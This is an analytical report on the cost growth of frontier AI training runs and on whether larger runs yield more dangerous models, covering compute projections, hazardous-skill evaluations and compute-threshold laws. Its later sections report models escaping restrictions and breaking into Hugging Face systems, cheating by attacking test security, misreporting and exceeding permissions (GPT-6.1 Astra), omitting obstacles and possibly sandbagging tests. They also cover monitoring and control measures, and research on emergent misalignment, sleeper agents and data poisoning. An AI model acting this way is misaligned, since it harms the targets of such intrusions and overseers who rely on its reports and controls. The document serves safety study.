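The study underestimated how fast power capacity for AI would grow. North America had about 3 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI's central projection of 47 per cent growth a year implied 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI put the world total for 2025 at 29.6 gigawatts. Even if only half of that was in the United States, American capacity was more than twice the projection.

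The supply of chips has also grown faster than the study required. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that stock only doubled each year, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's central estimate of 100 million for one run would then be less than a sixth of the total.

Training runs seem to have lagged behind the hardware. Training compute would have had to triple each year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. If nobody has done a larger run since, it would now have to grow about 4.5-fold a year. *The 2030 Compute Landscape* (Heffernan, 2026) puts current growth at fivefold a year and the leading system's power needs at nine gigawatts, 50% more than Epoch AI expected.

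Epoch AI may have assumed too long a run. It calculated that a 5-gigawatt campus could manage 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the run lasted more than 300 days, but its later work put the longest sensible run at about 260 days, with a wide margin of error. The earlier study also came out just before developers moved much of their effort into post-training, which depends more on good tasks than on web text.

### OpenAI's $121 billion

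OpenAI's plans are the best evidence that somebody intends to spend sums this large. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the company expected to spend $121 billion on computing power for AI research in 2028, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. That figure covers a full year of R&D compute, which is far more than one run.

The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relies on documents seen by The Information, puts OpenAI's forecast training spending at $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. In press coverage quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, spending is forecast to be slightly higher in 2029 than in 2028, then fall below "$100 million" in 2030, plainly a slip for billion. These figures are fairly consistent, since subtracting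 spending for 2026 through 2028 from $440 billion leaves $222 billion, enough for about $125 billion in 2029 and $97 billion in 2030. The Journal's figure for 2026 is lower than The Decoder's, at just over $25 billion, perhaps because they count different things.

OpenAI's final runs in 2028 would cost about $12 billion in total if they took the same share of its research computing as in 2024, or $27 billion if they took the same share as at MiniMax. For a single run to cost $100 billion, OpenAI would have to spend 83 per cent of the year's research computing on it and give up most of its experiments. It could do this in principle, and 2028 is the first year in which its plan would allow it.

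Under the plan, spending also roughly doubles in 2027, nearly doubles again in 2028 and then stops growing. That is slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth in the cost of final runs since 2016. The drop in 2030 helps OpenAI reach the positive cash flow of $39 billion it has forecast for that year, after an outflow of $51 billion the year before.

OpenAI has since raised its overall budget. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for computing by 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion in one set of projections, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026), and $856 billion in the presentation that Stan describes. Stan warns that the February figure may cover fewer things than the July one. Nobody outside the company knows whether research spending rose in proportion to the total, from The Decoder's $665 billion for training and running models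 to $856 billion. If it did, research spending in 2028 would be about $156 billion.

According to the same reporting, Anthropic's spending on training would pass $30 billion a year in 2029. That forecast is probably out of date, since Anthropic spent $18.85 billion on computing of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026 and has signed contracts for far more.

### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

An October 2026 report by Deutsche Bank's research institute gives an even larger sum. UDN's *川普改稱超級智慧 德銀：真正的「超級智慧」或許永遠無法實現* reports that Adrian Cox, a strategist at the bank, wrote it with Azeem Azhar, founder of the research group Exponential View. They assume that training artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or beats people at particular mental tasks, would take 10³⁰ FLOP. According to Sina's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), doing this in four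 months would require about 7.8 million of Nvidia's current Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power, and the hardware would cost about $900 billion.

So the $900 billion is the price of a cluster. If the cluster loses 32 per cent of its value a year, a four-month training run would use up about $96 billion of that value. Operating costs at Epoch AI's rate would add $8 billion, for a total of about $104 billion. The bank expects the costs of both the cluster and the run to fall. If current trends continue, by 2030 the hardware might cost $200 billion and the run about $20 billion. Quoting $900 billion as the price of a training run overstates it about ninefold at today's prices and 45-fold at the bank's projected prices for 2030.

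The figure of 10³⁰ FLOP is an assumption. Nobody knows how much computing AGI would take, or whether more computing alone would produce it. The bank's hardware assumptions are also optimistic. Each chip would have to sustain about 12 quadrillion operations a second, some twelve times an H100's 16-bit peak, which is only possible with low-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI's run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $20 billion today on the same assumptions, but $280 billion on H100s at 16 bits. Estimating a run's cost from its computation therefore requires specifying the chips and the precision.

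The Russian news agency Interfax's article *В Deutsche Bank считают, что лучшие ИИ-модели к 2030 году будут "суперинтеллектом"* gives another set of figures from the report, in which training AGI needs perhaps 6 gigawatts and infrastructure worth $300 billion to $500 billion. A 6-gigawatt cluster of Vera Rubin chips would take about 17 months to reach 10³⁰ FLOP, so these figures imply a much longer run or better chips.

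### Extending the trend

A simple extrapolation shows when a run might really cost hundreds of billions in chip time. If the most expensive run today costs $1 billion and costs grow by a factor g each year, the number of years to reach a given price is

years = ln(price ÷ $1 billion) ÷ ln g

| Growth in cost per year | Years to $100 billion | Years to $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 5.3 (early 2032) | 6.5 (mid-2033) |
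| 4 times | 3.3 (spring 2030) | 4.1 (early 2031) |

The factor of 2.4 is the historical annual growth in cost. The factor of 4 is Epoch AI's figure for annual growth in computation, and applying it to cost overstates the growth because each dollar buys more computing every year. If computation grows fourfold a year and chips improve by a factor of 1.35, costs grow about threefold. At that rate, a run would cost $100 billion in 4.2 years and $300 billion in 5.2.

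The dates depend less on the starting cost than on the growth rate. If the most expensive run so far cost $500 million, the dates in the first row would be about nine months later. If a company has secretly spent $5 billion on a run, a $100 billion run would be about three and a half years away at 2.4-fold annual growth.

These dates are doubtful because developers' other computing would have to grow too. If final runs kept taking a tenth of research computing, a developer doing a $300 billion run would need to spend $3 trillion on research computing, about 2.5 per cent of the world's present output. It would also need chips to serve customers. Either final runs will take a much larger share of the budget than they do now, or the trend will flatten well before $300 billion.

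### What could stop the growth

Money is the most obvious limit in the long run. A developer has to commit to data centres one or two years before it knows what it will earn. The more its plans depend on exponential growth, the less room it has for growth slightly below forecast. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year and might in theory have reached $1 trillion. Amodei told an interviewer at the time that if he bought $1 trillion of computing and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could stop the company from going bankrupt (Fortune, 2026).

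OpenAI faces the same risk. It expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, so even if it meets that forecast, a $300 billion run would take most of its 2030 revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028, when its spending on research computing is due to pass $100 billion.

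But finance probably won't hold developers back in the next year or two. Epoch AI concluded this in August 2026 from how Anthropic paid for its expansion. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and by May 2026 that revenue had passed $47 billion. Broadcom and the investment firms behind the TPU deal want to repeat it for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028, to be shared among several developers. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would be about $760 billion of infrastructure. However, such loans depend on steady rent, and a developer would earn nothing from the chips during one enormous run.

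Electricity takes longer to arrange than loans. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) puts the wait for transformers, which connect a site to the grid, at more than 160 weeks. A developer that wants new power for a run in 2030 may have to order equipment in 2027. Local opposition is also growing, and New York has enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centres. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that a determined buyer that planned three to five years ahead could avoid much of this by building its own gas or solar plants, for about 40 per cent of the price of the chips.

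Epoch AI identified two bottlenecks in chip supply, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Its estimate in the table ranges from 20 million to 400 million chips because it was so uncertain about the supply. Even 20 million chips would allow a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, so a memory shortage would be more likely to raise the price of a giant run than to prevent one.

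Disappointing results like those of GPT-4.5 could end the trend sooner than any shortage. Falling prices also reduce the value of a lead. Sina reports that the price of using AI of a given ability has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a developer that spent $100 billion on a run would have little time to charge a premium before others offered something as good for much less.

### What could keep it going

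Revenue, however, is a force toward larger runs, and the strongest one. Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in five months from sales of existing models, and if the next generation sells as well, a $10 billion run could pay for itself quickly. Developers don't need to believe in superintelligence to make that bet. Cox and Azhar think superintelligence may never arrive, and Deutsche Bank still expects spending on AI to pay off in its central scenario.

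Training across several sites would avoid the limit of any one site's power supply. Each site works on part of a batch, and the sites then exchange their adjustments so that all start the next step with the same weights. Google probably trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre. Epoch AI thought a single campus or local grid was unlikely to supply more than 10 gigawatts by 2030, so Deutsche Bank's 26-gigawatt cluster would need to be spread across several sites.

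The links between sites have to be very fast, but the required speeds are probably achievable. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP under the 20-token rule would have about 40 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, one full set of adjustments is about 0.65 petabits. A link carrying 4 petabits a second, the low end of what Epoch AI expected, could send that in about a sixth of a second. Epoch AI judged that bandwidth would be a smaller obstacle than power.

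AI-assisted research could raise or lower spending on training runs. If models can design and run experiments, developers may find more ways to turn extra computing into ability, which would make a large run a better investment. But the same research also reduces the computing needed to reach a given ability. Deutsche Bank expects the time experiments take, the difficulty of checking results and the speed of chip manufacture to limit the gains.

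Even without acceleration, better methods and chips together cut the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year. At that rate, whatever a $300 billion run could achieve today would cost about $1.1 billion in four years. A developer could then reach that level with a run costing roughly as much as today's largest, several years before spending would reach $300 billion on its historical trend.

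## Whether larger runs produce more dangerous models

Larger training runs generally produce more capable models. How dangerous those models are depends on which skills they gain and how they behave when using them. A model that can break into well-protected computers is a hazard if criminals can get its help, or if it attacks targets nobody asked it to attack. The effect of larger runs on behaviour is much less clear than their effect on skill.

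### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing similar models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) did this for several model families in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. Versions of GPT-3 got nearly every problem wrong on an arithmetic test until training computation reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models scored little better than chance until training reached roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted either jump.

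Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created many of the jumps. Tests often give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of completing the task = p¹⁰

If every tenfold increase in training computation halves the error rate per step, the results look like this:

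| Training computation | Error per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% |

The error rate falls steadily, while the chance of success rises from almost zero to more than half. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give credit for partly correct answers, its scores improved gradually instead of jumping sharply. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

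This helps with forecasting but is only partly reassuring about danger. An attack that needs ten steps fails if any one of them fails, so only the all-or-nothing score matters to the victim. Partial credit gives developers earlier warning. In the example, developers who counted completed steps would see clear progress while the model was still failing at 99 out of 100 complete attacks.

The choice of score doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks, even when scoring gave partial credit, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain point. The experiments on these jumps are small by current standards. Training the largest model in Wei and colleagues' comparison took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of Epoch AI's figure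 for Grok 4.

### Forecasting a run before it starts

Developers are best at forecasting a model's average error in predicting text. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had accurately predicted the model's error from runs using at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Particular skills are harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on a task improved predictably with scale in only 39 per cent of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely.

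Post-training may be more predictable than this suggests, at least when the developer keeps the method fixed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the results of many reinforcement learning runs, then used the method to predict the performance of a run that took 100,000 chip-hours. That run was far smaller than Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at 246 million chip-hours. The scores also measured ordinary problem-solving, so a developer can't use such a curve to predict directly how good its next model will be at hacking.

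Google DeepMind's results in 2026 support the same conclusion and are some of the best recent evidence that scale still matters at the frontier. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed the extra gain to more computing and more organisational investment. However, the result doesn't separate the effects of these two factors, and a general index is weak evidence about any one hazardous skill.

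### Did hazardous skills follow size?

OpenAI's safety assessments of early 2025 allow a rough comparison, because training compute has been estimated for some of the models. GPT-4.5 was then the company's largest model. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, used a version of the reasoning model o3. Epoch AI can't estimate o3's training compute from its test scores, because o3 uses so much computing to answer questions. But it thinks o3 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and evidence from GPT-4.5's hardware suggests the gap was wider.

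OpenAI published its assessments of the two systems two days apart. It rated GPT-4.5 low risk for both cybersecurity and autonomy, and deep research medium risk for both. Some combination of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and web access had added more risk than a bigger pre-training run. Later that year OpenAI began treating GPT-5's reasoning model as a high risk for biological weapons, although GPT-5 very probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

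The models of 2026 are far more capable, but outsiders know less about how OpenAI made them. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of the Preparedness Framework, its system for rating hazardous skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100 per cent on one public test of this skill. Because the training data might have included material from that test, OpenAI built another from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, and Astra found two new flaws while taking it.

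None of this shows how much of Astra's skill came from scale. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, does not give the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. OpenAI credited "advances across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in a statement quoted in the Fox Business article *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

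Two models that OpenAI released together in November provide a better test. GPT-6.2 Astra is the flagship, and GPT-6.2 Sol is a lighter model for everyday work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives their results in exploiting browser flaws disclosed between June and August. An attempt counted as successful if the model made the browser run instructions of its choosing.

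| Model | Price per million output tokens | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | $50 | 31.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | $40 | 53.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | $10 | 50.5% |

Sol did far better than the previous flagship at a fifth of the price, and almost as well as the new one. If price is a rough guide to size, about ten weeks of other improvements mattered much more than the difference in size between the two November models. Sol and the new flagship both reached Critical for cybersecurity, so a rule that covered only the flagship would have missed Sol, which was nearly as capable.

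But Sol's low price doesn't prove that its skill was cheap to develop. OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of a larger model, or spent heavily on its reinforcement learning. In the first case, a big run would still have been necessary to produce that skill. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether it did either.

The flagship, Astra, was clearly ahead of Sol in one area, AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to contribute to AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra reached the High level in this area and Sol did not. The tests included speeding up the training of a small language model and finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed. This supports a narrower version of the worry about size, since the skill that could speed up all the others appeared first in the more expensive model.

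The biology results conflict. Both November models count as High, one level below Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's own tests, while one outside evaluator found large improvements and another found a mixture of gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed, whether deliberately or not. If so, test scores may become less informative as models improve, which would make the relation between size and hazardous skill harder to measure.

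How a company configures a model also affects what users can do with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI made the limits on GPT-6.2 Astra so strict that it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Two customers can therefore face very different levels of risk from the same weights. But limits on customers don't determine what a model will do inside the company that trains it.

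### More skill, better or worse behaviour

GPT-6 Astra was more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and lighter OpenAI model, and behaved better by most of OpenAI's measures. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the trials and Astra in none. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol.

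On a different test, however, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated unauthorised supply-chain attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI later added a warning to its system card that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra often recognises tests, so its perfect score on cheating is weaker evidence of how it behaves outside them.

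OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

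The most likely explanation seems to be a side effect of post-training that has little to do with size. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls model laziness, the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in this respect. A model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also bypass the ones its user wanted it to respect, and Jain described the balance as difficult. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it shelved the model, and it hasn't published the size of the run.

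Less than two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour but more often left out obstacles when it reported on its work. Behaviour had thus changed in different directions across three versions of one product line within eleven weeks. Training computation almost certainly didn't rise and fall with these changes, so it can't be the main explanation for them. More computation might still increase the danger, since the same lapse in honesty matters more in a more capable model.

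### What led to OpenAI's training pause

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that in July, during an internal test of hacking skills, several OpenAI models escaped their restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which is Amodei's example of a group failure. The pause followed this incident. The second is early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, which led to stricter requirements for security and monitoring.

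The pause applied to reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, carried on with smaller ones under tighter controls, and started the large run on 28 August. So the company treated its largest run as a special risk, at least until it had tested its safeguards at a smaller scale.

But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, not to Astra. The incident therefore shows that this kind of behaviour didn't depend on the company's strongest model. It doesn't show that a small run is enough, because the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Sol's size, which could be very large by the standards of a few years ago.

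Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both named their reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models earn rewards, as a source of such problems. A model that finds a way to cheat on a task still earns the reward, so training can strengthen the habit of cheating. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that investigated the incident, concluded that the models were pursuing a high score and had no longer-term plan. The amount of computing used to run the models also mattered. OpenAI found that the models responsible had been reasoning at very great length, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer on a problem.

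A larger run can still add risk in a way that has nothing to do with the skill of the finished model. During reinforcement learning a model attempts a huge number of tasks, often with access to tools, and each attempt is a chance for something to go wrong. Suppose one attempt in a million gets past the controls:

100,000 attempts: 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 10%

1 million attempts: 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

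10 million attempts: 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

Controls that are good enough for a small run may therefore be inadequate for one a hundred times as long. The same arithmetic applies to a finished model with many users, so the risk isn't unique to training. Training differs mainly because the model is still changing and the developer may not yet know what it can do.

OpenAI responded by isolating its training systems more strictly and using other models to watch for misbehaviour. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors, so larger runs need more computing for monitoring. Mint reports that in September a model in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. The new monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. Its August rules required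 staff to pause within 30 minutes after the most serious alerts unless they could show that the alarm was false.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. It resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Misalignment in small models

Researchers can also produce bad behaviour deliberately, and this takes very little computing. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, it gave bad answers, such as that AI should enslave people, about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original model never did.

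When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the broader misbehaviour didn't appear, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause. The model seemed to have learned something from the original examples about the sort of assistant that would deceive a user. An open model with 32 billion weights showed the same misbehaviour less often. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced it in a model with only half a billion weights.

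The examples don't have to look harmful, either. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, a stress test of how the company screens training data. They told Claude to write data that would pass the screen but make a small research model misbehave. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

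These experiments disprove the idea that misalignment requires a giant training run. They don't show that small models are as dangerous as large ones, since a model with half a billion weights can do very little to enslave people, even if that is its goal. The researchers also caused the misalignment deliberately, so the results don't show how often it arises by accident.

The evidence so far suggests that larger models are no better at resisting such influences. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to behave badly when their input contained a particular trigger, then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. The behavior persisted most in the largest models they tested. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 harmful documents were enough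 to plant a hidden flaw in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

If that result held for frontier models, the extra data in a bigger run would give no protection, and the developer would have far more documents to check. But a model with 13 billion weights is still small, and the flaw only made the models produce gibberish. To find out whether a large model has such a problem, its developer has to test that model.

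### Who gets an ability first

Better methods and chips reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) describe two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More developers can afford to train a model with a given ability (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Because the performance effect also benefits the largest spenders, they tend to reach new abilities first and can keep their lead while older abilities spread.

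The fall in cost can be steep. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. For language models, the cost of a given ability falls about 4.05-fold a year on Epoch AI's estimates. Suppose a dangerous ability takes a $1 billion run today. A developer with a smaller budget can reach it after

years = ln($1 billion ÷ budget) ÷ ln 4.05

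| Budget for one run | Time until the ability is affordable |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | now |
| $50 million | 2.1 years |
| $1 million | 4.9 years |
| $10,000 | 8.2 years |

This is the access effect. The performance effect is that, over the same 2.1 years, a developer that still spends $1 billion becomes able to do the equivalent of a $20 billion run at today's efficiency. It remains 20 times ahead of the $50 million developer, which has only just matched the original $1 billion run. If the leader's spending also grows 2.4-fold a year, its advantage widens to about 130 times.

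Defenders can use the time shown in the table. A leading developer that discovers a dangerous ability can warn others and build protections before it spreads, as Anthropic tried to do by giving Mythos to selected organisations. Pilz and colleagues therefore think it especially important that the largest spenders test their models and share what they learn. They also note that a developer may overlook an ability until after release, and that a lead doesn't always help. For example, a better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

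These dates depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. If efficiency only doubled each year, the $50 million developer would wait 4.3 years. The calculation also assumes that each developer uses only what it trains itself, but someone could steal the stronger model's weights, download them if the owner published them, or train on that model's outputs. Any of these could shorten the wait to months or less. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the skills behind the Hugging Face incident.

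Some dangerous abilities don't require large training runs. Pilz and colleagues say that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and they warn that similar tools could help in making biological weapons. They expect most, but not all, dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

On this account, a very expensive run is dangerous mainly because it produces a new ability before anybody has prepared for it. Cheaper runs a few years later give more people the same ability. Which is worse depends on whether the first developer is careful and how well others use the time in between to prepare.

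### Training computation as a legal test

Two laws use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The chip time for runs of these sizes costs about $14 million and $140 million, assuming H100s at $2 an hour and 40 per cent of peak speed. A $300 billion run would use about 2,000 times as much computation as California's threshold.

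Both laws are in force. The EU's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. Developers must test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the same category if it has a comparable impact.

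California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information about new models and report critical incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. This last requirement is relevant to cases like the Hugging Face incident, in which the main model was never meant for release.

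The number of models above the compute thresholds has grown quickly. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models that had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might have. Only two of these had estimates above 10²⁶, Grok 3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count for late 2026.

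The case for such thresholds is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training computation is related to capability, easy to measure and hard to reduce without making the model worse. A developer also knows the amount before the run begins, when there is no model to test. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and think the results of that examination, rather than the amount of computation, should decide what precautions a developer takes.

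Thresholds also spare small companies from rules designed for a few very large ones. Amodei has defended Anthropic's policy proposals on this ground, saying that many of the rules the company has supported exempt developers with low revenue or low spending on training (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

Hooker (2024) is much more critical. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the relation between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Small models often outperform larger ones from a year or two before because of better data and methods. Developers can also improve a model through distillation, tools or longer reasoning at the time of use, little of which is counted in its training computation. If governments use thresholds, she thinks they should adjust them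 over time and combine computation with other measures of risk.

The 2026 cases support both sides, because computation is useful as a first filter but is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The EU's threshold would almost certainly catch every frontier model discussed here, including the lighter ones. It would miss AlphaFold and the deliberately misaligned small models, though the small ones are not capable enough to do much harm. But GPT-4.5 used more computation than some more hazardous reasoning models, and nothing suggests that computation would have distinguished the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra from the versions released before and after it.

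A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same abilities, which would also undermine MIRI's cap. After three years of progress at the usual rate, a developer could match GPT-4 with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, more and more models exceed that threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would leave fewer models to examine but exempt more that match earlier frontier models. Lowering it towards MIRI's level would cover many harmless models.

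The lawmakers expected to adjust their rules. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definition of a frontier model needs updating.

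## What combining existing models costs and achieves

Developers can make a finished model much more capable with little further training. They can connect it to tools, let it attempt a problem many times, or set thousands of copies to work together. Some of these methods cost almost nothing if someone else has already paid to train the model.

### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Researchers had tested these techniques on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

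gain = C′ ÷ C

The gain from a technique is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was at least 20. The fine-tuning took about a thousandth of the computation used to train the original model.

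| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use five tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Learning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding that lets a model plan, remember and retry (LATS) | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
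| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1 per cent would be $500,000 and 0.01 per cent would be $5,000. Far more people can afford these amounts than a frontier training run.

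A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computation. A calculator helps only with sums, whereas extra training tends to improve a model at most things. Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 on that task and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have much confidence in any single estimate.

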